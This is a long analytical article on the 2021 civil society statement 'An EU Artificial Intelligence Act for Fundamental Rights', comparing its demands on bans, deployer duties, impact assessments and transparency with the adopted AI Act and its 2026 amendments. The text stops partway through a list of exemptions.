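# "An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights": the 2021 civil society statement and what became of its demands

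## The statement and the draft law it answered

*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* is a joint statement by more than 100 civil society organisations, published on 30 November 2021. It sets out nine goals for amending the first draft of the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed seven months earlier.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, coordinated the work, according to *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act*, a Computer Weekly news report from the launch. Nine organisations drafted the text with EDRi. Five also campaign on digital rights: Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom, epicenter.works and the Panoptykon Foundation. The other four were the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials (criminal justice), PICUM (undocumented migrants) and ANEC (consumers' interests in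 technical standards). This mix probably explains why so much of the document covers policing, borders, accessibility and standards.

The text gives the number of signatories as 114, but the list beneath it has 120 names. Other counts range from 115 in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* to 123 in a follow-up of May 2022, presumably because signatures kept coming in. The signatories included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International, the trade union federation UNI Europa, the Chaos Computer Club, the Movement of Asylum Seekers in Ireland, the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance and the Future of Life Institute. A note at the end describes the text as a baseline, since some signatories wanted more.

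### What the Commission had proposed

In the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission drafts a law, and the Council (the governments of the member states) and the European Parliament amend it until they agree on one text. The coalition addressed its demands to the Council and the Parliament.

The Commission published the draft on 21 April 2021. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the law to gaps in existing rules where AI threatened health, safety or fundamental rights, and to the EU's fear that member states would fill those gaps with diverging national laws and split the single market. The legal technique came from product safety, where the maker of a product checks it against common European requirements before selling it. To do so, the maker can rely on harmonised standards, which are technical standards written by a European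 standards body. A firm that follows them is presumed to meet the law.

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. Article 5 banned the uses at the highest level, called prohibited practices. These were manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm, exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and, with listed exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database, either live ("real-time") or from recordings ("post").

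The second group was high-risk systems, which the draft allowed if they met its main requirements, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. Some were parts of products such as medical devices. Those that mattered to the coalition counted as high-risk because Annex III listed their uses. The Commission had arranged this list under eight area headings, and it included recruitment, credit scoring and police risk assessments. The third group was systems that might deceive people, such as chatbots, for which Article 52 required only disclosure. Voluntary codes of conduct covered everything else.

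The law distinguishes throughout between providers and deployers. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that runs applications through it is a deployer. In 2021 the Commission and the coalition both called deployers "users". *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper, reproduces the Commission's wording.

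Nearly all the duties in the draft fell on providers, who had to assess a high-risk system before selling it and enter it in a public EU database. National market surveillance authorities were to enforce the rules, and under the adopted Act they also receive complaints. Product safety law can mostly leave it to makers and inspectors to protect the buyer of a faulty product, such as a kettle, because the buyer is usually the person it injures. Employers buy ranking software, but its errors harm job applicants, and the draft gave applicants no rights of their own and no way to seek redress.

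### The nine goals

The coalition asked the Council and Parliament for:

1. A flexible approach to risk, with lists of banned, high-risk and limited-risk systems that the EU can update.
2. Bans on all AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights.
3. Duties on deployers of high-risk systems, above all a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a written assessment, made before first use, of how the system may affect people's rights.
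4. Public transparency about where, by whom and for what purpose organisations use high-risk systems.
5. Individual rights and redress for people whom AI systems affect.
6. Accessibility for persons with disabilities, whatever a system's level of risk.
7. Public information on the resources that AI systems consume and the emissions they cause.
8. Harmonised standards that deal only with technical questions, and a seat for civil society where experts write them.
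9. A law that "works for everyone", which in practice meant fewer exemptions, better-funded authorities, data protection for persons with disabilities and equal rules for systems that affect people outside the EU.

### Why the coalition wanted open lists and duties on deployers

The coalition called the draft's approach to risk "dysfunctional", arguing that a system's risk depends partly on the context in which someone uses it. For example, one police force might use a program that matches faces against a database to search station footage for a missing child. Another might use the same program, with the same paperwork from the provider, to identify people who attended a demonstration. A legislator who assigns the program to a category beforehand cannot know everything that makes it dangerous, and neither can the company that sells it.

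If nobody can fully determine the level of risk in advance, the lists have to be open to change. The draft let the Commission add systems to Annex III, but only under the eight existing headings, and gave it no similar power over the bans in Article 5 or the disclosure duties in Article 52. The coalition wanted one procedure for updating all three lists, with the power to change Annex III's headings. It also wanted immediate additions to Annex III, including healthcare, insurance and the prediction of migration.

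An open list helps with uses that lawmakers did not foresee, but it does not address differences in how carefully organisations use a listed system. The coalition therefore wanted to place duties on the organisations deploying these systems, since they create the context of use and know it. Before each deployment, they would have to identify the groups likely to be affected, assess the effects on those groups' rights, check that the system complied with the Act, and publish the results in the EU database.

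The EU's own data protection authorities had reasoned similarly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions, issued *Joint Opinion 5/2021* on the draft on 18 June 2021. The opinion notes that a provider cannot always assess every use of its system, so its assessment will be more general than one by the user. It also warns that an exhaustive list of high-risk systems could have a "black-and-white effect" and miss very risky situations.

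The argument has a weakness. Annex III already sorts systems largely by use (recruitment, credit, policing), so the Commission had considered context, though coarsely. An unlisted system can also do harm in the wrong setting. For deployers of such systems, the coalition asked only that the EU "encourage" preliminary assessments, which leaves a gap until someone amends the list. In its launch notice, AlgorithmWatch wrote that *if* lawmakers adopt this risk-based approach, it must include a way to update every category, which suggests that at least one drafter accepted the framework reluctantly.

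Fixed categories let firms find out in advance what the law requires of them. The European Parliament's official summary lists legal certainty "to facilitate investment and innovation in AI" among the draft's objectives. Certainty matters most for the bans, because an update could outlaw a product that a company had spent years developing. Under the draft, a breach of Article 5 could cost the company €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The coalition proposed writing criteria for unacceptable and limited risk into the Act itself, which would help developers predict what might be added. These would still provide less certainty than a closed list, since criteria broad enough to cover unforeseen uses would be open to legal dispute, and the coalition did not propose any wording for them. In the adopted Act, as Smuha points out, the annexes can change over time but the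 list of prohibited practices cannot.

### From draft to law

The Council adopted its position unanimously in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which signed the statement. The two then negotiated behind closed doors, with the Commission assisting, in meetings called trilogues. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) dates their provisional agreement to 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, according to the rights organisation Liberties, and it was formally signed in June. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most provisions due to apply two years later.

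The EU began to amend the law before that date. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify compliance, and on 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed on a text. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The press release, European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), says the amendments postpone some obligations and introduce a new ban on "nudifier" tools and on the creation of child sexual abuse material with AI. The amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force in July 2026.

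### Who influenced the text

The coalition kept working after November 2021. In May 2022 it compared a draft report by two parliamentary committees with its nine recommendations in *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022). Fourteen organisations, most of them drafters or signatories of the 2021 text, appealed to Parliament again in *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023). The number of supporters grew to 150 for the trilogues, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). There were also narrower campaigns, such as a letter against predictive policing that 38 organisations signed, according to Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*.

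Parliament's position of June 2023 adopted much of this. *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, Pop's analysis published by the European Institute of Public Administration, lists bans on live biometric identification in public spaces, predictive policing, and biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics. Parliament also wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in policing, at borders, and in workplaces and schools, whereas the coalition had asked for a general prohibition. Deployers would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and inform people subject to decisions by high-risk systems. Those people could demand an explanation and complain to a national authority. Parliament added a ban that was not in the statement, on building face databases by scraping images from the internet or surveillance footage.

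The European Parliament also rejected some demands. Sarah Chander, who led EDRi's work on the Act, wrote in *European Parliament on AI Act* that members voted against a right to an explanation for all AI systems and against a right for public-interest organisations to bring complaints.

Members of the coalition have claimed part of the credit. After the committee vote that preceded the plenary, Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* said the text included protections that the organisation and its partners had advocated. In their 2024 assessment, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, coalition members wrote that they had "successfully convinced" the institutions of the need for FRIAs and "successfully persuaded" them to put transparency duties on deployers. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems* says that the organisation led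 the campaign for that ban alongside EDRi and more than 50 other groups. Because these are campaigners' accounts of their own campaigns, they are good evidence of what the groups asked for and when, but much weaker evidence of why lawmakers agreed.

Others had made the same demands, in several cases earlier. The EDPB and EDPS wanted bans on biometric recognition in public spaces in any context, all social scoring, discriminatory biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition, with exceptions for uses such as health and research, and urged lawmakers to spell out the rights and remedies of affected people. A footnote in their opinion cites a 2020 report in which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights said that public and private organisations should assess how AI could harm fundamental rights. The idea behind the FRIA therefore predates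 the coalition's statement, though the coalition may have helped get it into the Act.

On 29 November 2021, one day before the statement's launch, the Council presidency circulated a compromise draft containing three changes that the coalition would demand the next day. Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) extends the ban on social scoring to private actors, protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, and adds insurance to the high-risk list. The statement cannot have been the original cause of these changes, but coalition members may still have influenced them, because many had been lobbying since before the Commission published its draft. EDRi had mobilised over 60 organisations by then and claims in *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses* that it had a concrete impact on the Commission's draft. Smuha's account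 offers some outside support for early influence, as it lists civil society organisations' demands among the reasons the Commission moved from voluntary ethics guidelines to binding rules.

Industry had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings members of Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. These figures measure access and are weak evidence of whose wording survived.

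*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024) traces the text through each stage of the procedure and finds that Parliament raised the level of fundamental rights protection, with the trilogues as the decisive moment. But the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to governments' reluctance to cede authority to the EU. The Council presidency's draft of November 2021 widened the ban on social scoring, but it already excluded national security from the law and slightly lengthened the list of purposes for which police could use live biometric identification.

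## The demand for wider bans

The coalition wanted lawmakers to widen all four bans in the 2021 draft and add five more. The table compares the statement's demands with Article 5 as it has stood since July 2026. The current wording comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Practice | 2021 draft | What the coalition wanted | Article 5 now | Verdict |
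| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | Ban if physical or psychological harm is likely | No need to prove harm | Ban if "significant harm" of any kind is likely | Partly met |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban for age and disability | Ban for any sensitive or protected characteristic | Adds "a specific social or economic situation" | Partly met |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Include private actors; drop the time element and the terms "trustworthiness" and "single score" | Ban for everyone; keeps the time element | Partly met |
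| Remote biometric identification in public | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Ban for everyone, live and recorded, without exceptions | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Refused |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | General ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban in public spaces, and everywhere if it sorts people by protected characteristics or gender identity | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Partly met |
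| "AI physiognomy" (judging character or beliefs from the body) | No ban | General ban | Ban on inferring political or religious beliefs, but not character | Partly met |
| Crime prediction | No ban | Ban for police and criminal justice authorities | Ban if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| Risk profiling of migrants | No ban | Ban if it restricts the right to asylum or makes procedures unfair | No ban | Refused |
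| Updating the list of bans | Only by new legislation | By the procedure for updating Annex III | Only by new legislation, with a yearly review | Refused |

*Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each ban has several conditions and applies only to systems that meet all of them. Every condition that lawmakers added therefore made a ban narrower. The main aid to interpreting the conditions is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

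### Manipulation, vulnerability and social scoring

The coalition objected to the harm test in the manipulation ban because it implied that a company could distort people's behaviour without harming them. The coalition considered the loss of autonomy a harm in itself. Lawmakers kept the test but no longer limited it to physical and psychological harm, so financial loss now counts. They also required the harm to be "significant". The coalition's version would have banned a shopping app that tricks customers into buying a €5 extra, but the Act might not, unless authorities add up the losses of all the customers. The threshold helps to separate manipulation from ordinary advertising, and other EU laws on consumer protection and online platforms cover some of the milder tricks.

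The coalition's list of vulnerabilities included health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, worker status and migration status. Lawmakers added only a person's social or economic situation. This addition may indirectly protect some of the same people, such as a migrant in extreme poverty, but a system that exploits someone's sexual orientation would be prohibited only if another ban covered it.

The coalition got most of what it wanted on social scoring. The ban now covers private companies and no longer uses the word "trustworthiness". It still requires an evaluation "over a certain period of time", and the score must lead to treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a welfare agency that uses data such as ethnic origin to estimate how likely benefit recipients are to commit fraud. This example suggests that the ban can cover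 social profiling already in use in Europe, as the coalition had asked.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, so a call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to detect whether its staff are angry. The scientific reason given in the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, is that these systems are often unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Lawmakers limited the ban to these two settings because employees and students are in a weak position there. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a police interrogation or an asylum interview, yet the Act allows emotion recognition in those cases as a high-risk use.

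Several respondents to a European Commission consultation in 2025 asked for a ban in sensitive contexts such as migration. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission saw no immediate need for one, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect people. But nobody could have gathered such evidence, because those rules did not yet apply. Lawmakers have since postponed them to 2 December 2027.

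The coalition's 2024 assessment is mistaken about biometric categorisation. It says that the Act prohibits both emotion recognition and biometric categorisation at work and in education, but lets police and migration authorities use them. That is roughly right for emotion recognition, but the ban on biometric categorisation in Article 5(1)(g) is not limited to work and education. For example, it prohibits a border agency from using travellers' faces to infer their religion.

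It is less clear whether the provision applies to the police. It ends with an exemption for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". One could read those words as exempting the police altogether, but the European Commission reads them more narrowly in its guidelines, as an exemption for labelling and filtering datasets, including by police. On that reading, police may label a collection of photographs but may not use a camera to guess which passers-by are Muslim.

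The ban is also narrower than the coalition wanted because its list of characteristics omits gender identity, health and disability, and because it applies only where a system categorises people individually. An advertising screen that estimates each viewer's age and gender remains legal under Article 5, although the coalition wanted to keep such systems out of public spaces entirely. This ban also doesn't cover a system meant to judge someone's honesty from their face, because honesty is not on the list.

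### Crime prediction and migration

The ban on crime prediction covers only programs that score people's risk of offending "solely" from a profile or their personality traits. Police may still use a program to support an officer's own assessment if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A police force could therefore try to make a banned program legal by adding a relevant fact and an officer's review. Whether this works will depend on how strictly authorities check that the officer really makes the assessment.

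Place-based prediction is a larger gap. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban does not cover programs that forecast which streets will see burglaries, or predictions about companies or administrative offences. The coalition's wording covered any police prediction of crime. But the Act goes further than the coalition asked in one respect, because the ban can also apply to private firms, such as banks that must screen customers for money laundering.

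Lawmakers refused the demand to ban risk profiling of migrants. Coalition members concluded in the 2024 assessment that none of the bans "meaningfully apply to the migration context". This is a little too strong, since the bans on social scoring and biometric categorisation do not exempt migration authorities. But none of the bans stops an authority from using AI to rate an asylum seeker as a security risk. When respondents to the 2025 consultation proposed a ban on AI in migration management, the European Commission listed it among ideas that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition, without discussing it further.

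### Remote biometric identification

The coalition wanted a ban that applied to everyone, covered recorded as well as live identification, and had no exceptions. It also wanted to stop companies from selling systems that customers would foreseeably use in prohibited ways. Article 5(1)(h) bans only the use of live identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, and it allows exceptions. A supermarket that scans shoppers' faces has to comply with data protection law, but this ban does not affect it.

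Police may still use live identification where it is strictly necessary to:

1. search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
2. prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. find or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

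These exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them, and a state can choose to allow only some or none. Police need prior authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and they must first assess its impact on fundamental rights and register the system. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.

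According to the recitals, which governments and Parliament agreed on, live identification affects the private lives of many people, may discourage them from demonstrating, and leaves little time to check or correct a match, but a substantial public interest outweighs these risks in a few narrowly defined situations. The argument for allowing it is strongest when a child has been abducted, because an hour's delay could matter.

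Coalition members replied in the 2024 assessment that a ban with exceptions signals that some mass surveillance is legitimate. They wrote that the Act "paves the way to legalise" certain uses for the first time in the EU. They are partly right. The Act itself does not authorise any use, and any country can keep a complete ban, but a government that wants live identification can now cite the three purposes that the Act exempts from its ban. Police who install cameras and software for those purposes can also use some of the same equipment to search recordings, which the Act regulates much more lightly.

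#### Recorded footage

The Act treats identification from recordings as high-risk rather than banning it, and Article 26(10) sets the rules for police. Lawmakers distinguished it from live identification because there is more time to check a result before anyone acts on it. The coalition considered both equally harmful. Extra time may prevent a wrongful arrest, but it does not protect the privacy of someone whom police correctly identify at a political meeting.

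To see how the rules differ, suppose that 5,000 people march through a city, one of them smashes a shop window, and street cameras record everything. Under the coalition's rule, police could watch the video and question witnesses, but they could not use face recognition on it at all. Under Article 26(10), it depends on what they want to find out:

- **Who broke the window?** Police can run the face of the person in the video against a database without authorisation, because this is the initial identification of a suspect from verifiable facts.
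- **Where did the suspect go?** Police can search the rest of the footage for the same face, but they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it, if a court can review the decision.
- **Who else was marching?** Police may not identify the whole crowd, because an untargeted search needs at least some link to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

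The other marchers have less protection if the march itself was illegal. If attending it is a crime, police can argue that everyone in the video is a suspect. They would still have to show that each search was strictly necessary.

Coalition members also warned that suspicion of any crime would be enough for a search, which they called a lower threshold than existing data protection law sets. Article 26(10) indeed sets no minimum seriousness for the offence, but it leaves the EU's data protection directive for police in force, so on paper the older threshold still applies.

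Article 26(10) does not apply until 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, public authorities generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

#### Hungary

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing the authorities to ban Pride marches. People who attend a banned march risk a fine of up to €500, and police may use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, which includes attending a banned march, according to eucrim's *Hungary*.

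Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the law's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used live or retrospective recognition. AlgorithmWatch argued that misdemeanours do not fall under the exceptions for live use. This seems clearly correct, since the exception for suspects requires a listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The AI Act had no applicable rule for recorded footage in 2025, which left only data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under the coalition's version of Article 5, it would not have mattered whether the recognition was live or retrospective.

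In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three organisations argued that Hungary's system amounted to live identification and asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* reports that they also wanted the Commission to seek interim measures from the Court of Justice. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* notes that EU lawmakers had not intervened by the Act's first anniversary in August 2025.

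Hungarian voters changed the situation before the EU did, and Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's in May 2026. Police accepted that year's Budapest Pride, although provisions they could have used against marchers were still in force that June, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The facial recognition powers come from separate acts that the previous parliament amended in 2025, so changing the child protection law does not by itself remove them.

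### Changing the list of bans

The coalition wanted the Commission to be able to add bans without new legislation, but lawmakers kept that decision for themselves. There is a democratic case for this, and the coalition made a similar argument about technical standards, saying that decisions on fundamental rights should remain with EU legislators. The coalition's two positions conflict only partly, because Parliament or the Council can block a Commission change to Annex III within three months, and could have been given the same veto over new bans.

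Article 112 instead requires the European Commission to assess every year whether Article 5 needs amending and to report to Parliament and the Council. The Commission can then propose legislation. For its first report, of 20 May 2026, it consulted governments and the public and examined 3,791 incidents in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Most governments that took part saw no need for changes, often because they had so little experience with the bans. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to the public consultation proposed new bans. This figure is a poor measure of support for additions because the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list.

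The one potential gap the report identified in the bans was AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council had agreed to ban both 13 days earlier, so in its first test the review came after the political decision it was supposed to inform.

### Bans the coalition had not requested

The statement did not mention these practices or the untargeted scraping of facial images for face recognition databases, which lawmakers banned in 2024. The scraping ban has no exceptions, even for police. It supports the coalition's wider aim, since remote biometric identification needs a database to compare faces with.

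The 2026 bans have applied since 2 December. One covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches the bans by supplying a system intended to produce such content, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant modification. A deployer breaches them only by using a system to produce such content.

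EDRi and eight other organisations criticised these additions in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They accepted that the harms were severe but objected on three grounds:

- **Wording.** They feared that broad concepts of intimacy could lead companies to filter out consensual adult content and sexual health information, and that providers could be liable when someone circumvents the safeguards of a general-purpose system. The requirement of explicit consent and the test for safeguards answer part of this, though companies may still filter too much to be safe.
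- **Procedure.** They argued that lawmakers had bypassed the review under Article 112 and rushed the bans through a package meant for technical simplification. Article 112 is not the only legal route to a new ban, because any change to Article 5 needs ordinary legislation, and this was ordinary legislation. Their complaint about the lack of consultation with affected communities is stronger.
- **Selectivity.** They pointed out that lawmakers left other gaps open, such as emotion recognition in policing and migration, and the export of systems that are illegal to sell in the EU.

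The last objection is most relevant to the 2021 demand for an updatable list. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 included no new bans, yet new bans were in force a little over a year later. Legislation can evidently be quick when Parliament and governments agree that a practice is intolerable, but it is less useful to groups with little political support, such as migrants.

### Enforcement

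Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, slightly more than in the 2021 draft. Sources differ on when enforcement became possible. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, when the provisions on penalties began to apply. The Commission gives 2 August 2026, when the rules on market surveillance began to apply.

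Many countries failed to designate their authorities by the earlier date. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points still covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Some governments are also dividing the work among several bodies. Ireland's bill, for example, assigns the ban on emotion recognition at work to its employment regulator and other bans to the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

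In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced action under Article 5. National authorities now share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No fine or order under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026, 22 months after the first bans took effect.

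## Duties on organisations that use AI, and what the public can see

The AI Act allows most of the systems that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. Providers cannot foresee every use of a high-risk system, so the coalition wanted deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), check that the system complies with the Act, register each deployment and tell people that they are subject to the system. The FRIA would also have covered accessibility for persons with disabilities, the environment and the wider public interest.

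The adopted Act contains some version of all four duties, but most private companies escape the FRIA and registration.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, requires a FRIA from two groups of deployers:

1. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. They need one for any system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.
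2. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

Other private companies do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A city council that screens job applicants with AI must carry one out, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software in the same way is exempt, even though the risk to applicants is the same. The exemption saves small firms some paperwork, but it also applies to the largest employers.

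The deployer must complete the FRIA before it first uses the system, and must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

This list omits accessibility, the environment and the public interest. The deployer has to update the FRIA when circumstances change, but in similar cases it may reuse an earlier FRIA or rely on an assessment by the provider. Letting deployers rely on the provider is odd, given why the coalition wanted FRIAs.

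Deployers send the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the Commission's AI Office has to supply. The penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law, because the Act's list of breaches that lead to fines includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the assessment duty under Article 27.

Coalition members made three main criticisms in their 2024 assessment. The most fundamental was that deployers must list the risks but need not prevent them or decide whether they are acceptable. This is a fair reading of Article 27, which requires deployers to plan only for what they will do once a risk has materialised. A city could truthfully record that its system is likely to wrongly reject many disabled claimants, send the form to the authority and start using the system, all without breaching Article 27. Other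 provisions partly fill this gap. Under Article 26, deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. Discrimination and data protection law also apply, whether or not anyone has written a FRIA.

They also criticised the lack of a duty to consult the people affected. Negotiators had removed that duty at a late stage. The 2021 statement had not asked for it. The demand is sensible, because welfare claimants, for example, often know things about the system that its managers do not, but the Act's recitals only suggest consultation.

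The third criticism concerned secrecy. Police and migration authorities have to carry out FRIAs, but the public will not see even a summary. Deployers may also be exempt from sending the results to the market surveillance authority, but only where the authority has allowed a particular system onto the market for a limited period, for exceptional reasons such as public security, while the provider completes the required checks. Coalition members said governments often misuse such reasons as an excuse, but they implied that the exemption was broader than it is.

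Lawmakers did not adopt the demand that deployers verify a system's compliance. Article 26 instead requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities must also check that the provider has registered the system, and may not use it if it is unregistered. Checking registration is much easier than verifying compliance, but a provider can register a system that does not meet the requirements.

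### The EU database

The coalition called the planned database promising but pointed out that entries from providers alone would not show who used a high-risk system, where, or for what purpose.

Under the adopted Act, providers enter in a database their name, the system's name and purpose, the countries where it is available, the instructions for use, and a "basic and concise description" of its data and operating logic. The coalition had wanted more technical detail, including the main design choices and what the system optimises for. It did get a database that is publicly searchable and machine-readable.

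Public authorities, EU institutions and anyone acting on their behalf must also register their use of a system. Their entry links to the provider's and summarises the FRIA and the data protection impact assessment, a similar document that EU data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data. Private deployers do not have to register.

Lawmakers probably drew this line because public bodies have to account for their decisions, and people cannot take a benefit claim to a competing welfare office. Companies could also object that competitors would learn from public entries how they work. This reasoning is less convincing for banks and insurers, because they have to write a FRIA anyway and publishing a summary would take little extra work. Only the market surveillance authority currently receives the results.

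For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, providers and deployers register in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can see. The entries are also shorter, because providers leave out the description of data and logic, and deployers leave out both summaries. Coalition members objected that the public could not find out whether an authority uses a high-risk system.

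Police have good reason to hide some details, since a suspect who knows how a system works may be able to evade it. But this hardly justifies hiding that an immigration service uses software to assess asylum claims. Lawmakers could have kept the technical details secret but still published the names of the authority and the system.

### Telling people that an organisation is using AI

The 2021 draft required notices for chatbots and a few other systems, but did not require them for systems just because they were high-risk. The coalition called this incoherent, because people would be told that they were talking to a chatbot but not that an algorithm had helped to refuse them a loan.

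Lawmakers largely fixed this in Article 26(11), which applies to private companies too. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used on them. Employers must also inform their workers and workers' representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

The coalition wanted each notice to name the operator, explain the purpose, mention the right to an explanation and link to the database. Article 26(11) only requires organisations to disclose that they are using a high-risk system. The recitals add the purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but they are not binding. For police, the provision refers to the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement, which lets member states delay or withhold information to protect an investigation.

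The separate disclosure duties, now in Article 50, cover chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The coalition wanted to remove the exemptions for law enforcement, but lawmakers kept them. The 2021 draft let police use biometric categorisation without telling the people exposed to it, and the adopted Act also lets them do this with emotion recognition. An exemption makes sense for an undercover chatbot, which would be useless if it had to identify itself, but less sense for emotion recognition in an interview room, where the suspect already knows that the police are investigating.

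### Which systems count as high-risk

All the duties in Articles 26 and 27 depend on whether a system counts as high-risk, so the coalition also tried to lengthen the list in Annex III. It had mixed success:

- **Biometrics.** The coalition wanted to cover all systems that use physical, behavioural or biometric data. The list now covers remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, but not verification, where a system only checks that people are who they claim to be.
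- **Insurance.** Lawmakers added life and health insurance, but not other kinds.
- **Healthcare.** There is no separate heading, but the list includes systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare or which emergency patients to treat first. Many other medical systems are high-risk because they are medical devices.
- **Predicting migration.** Lawmakers did not add this. The 2024 assessment criticises the omission of forecasting tools that authorities can use to stop people before they reach a border.

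Lawmakers also refused to let the Commission add new areas to the existing eight. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use within those areas only if the risk is at least as great as that of systems already on the list. It could add migration forecasting, because migration is one of the areas. Companion chatbots do not obviously fit any area, so adding them would probably take new legislation. Article 7 also lets the Commission remove systems that no longer pose a significant risk.

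#### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The 2021 draft treated every system in Annex III as high-risk. Article 6(3) now exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, provided that it does one of four things:

1. performs a narrow procedural task;
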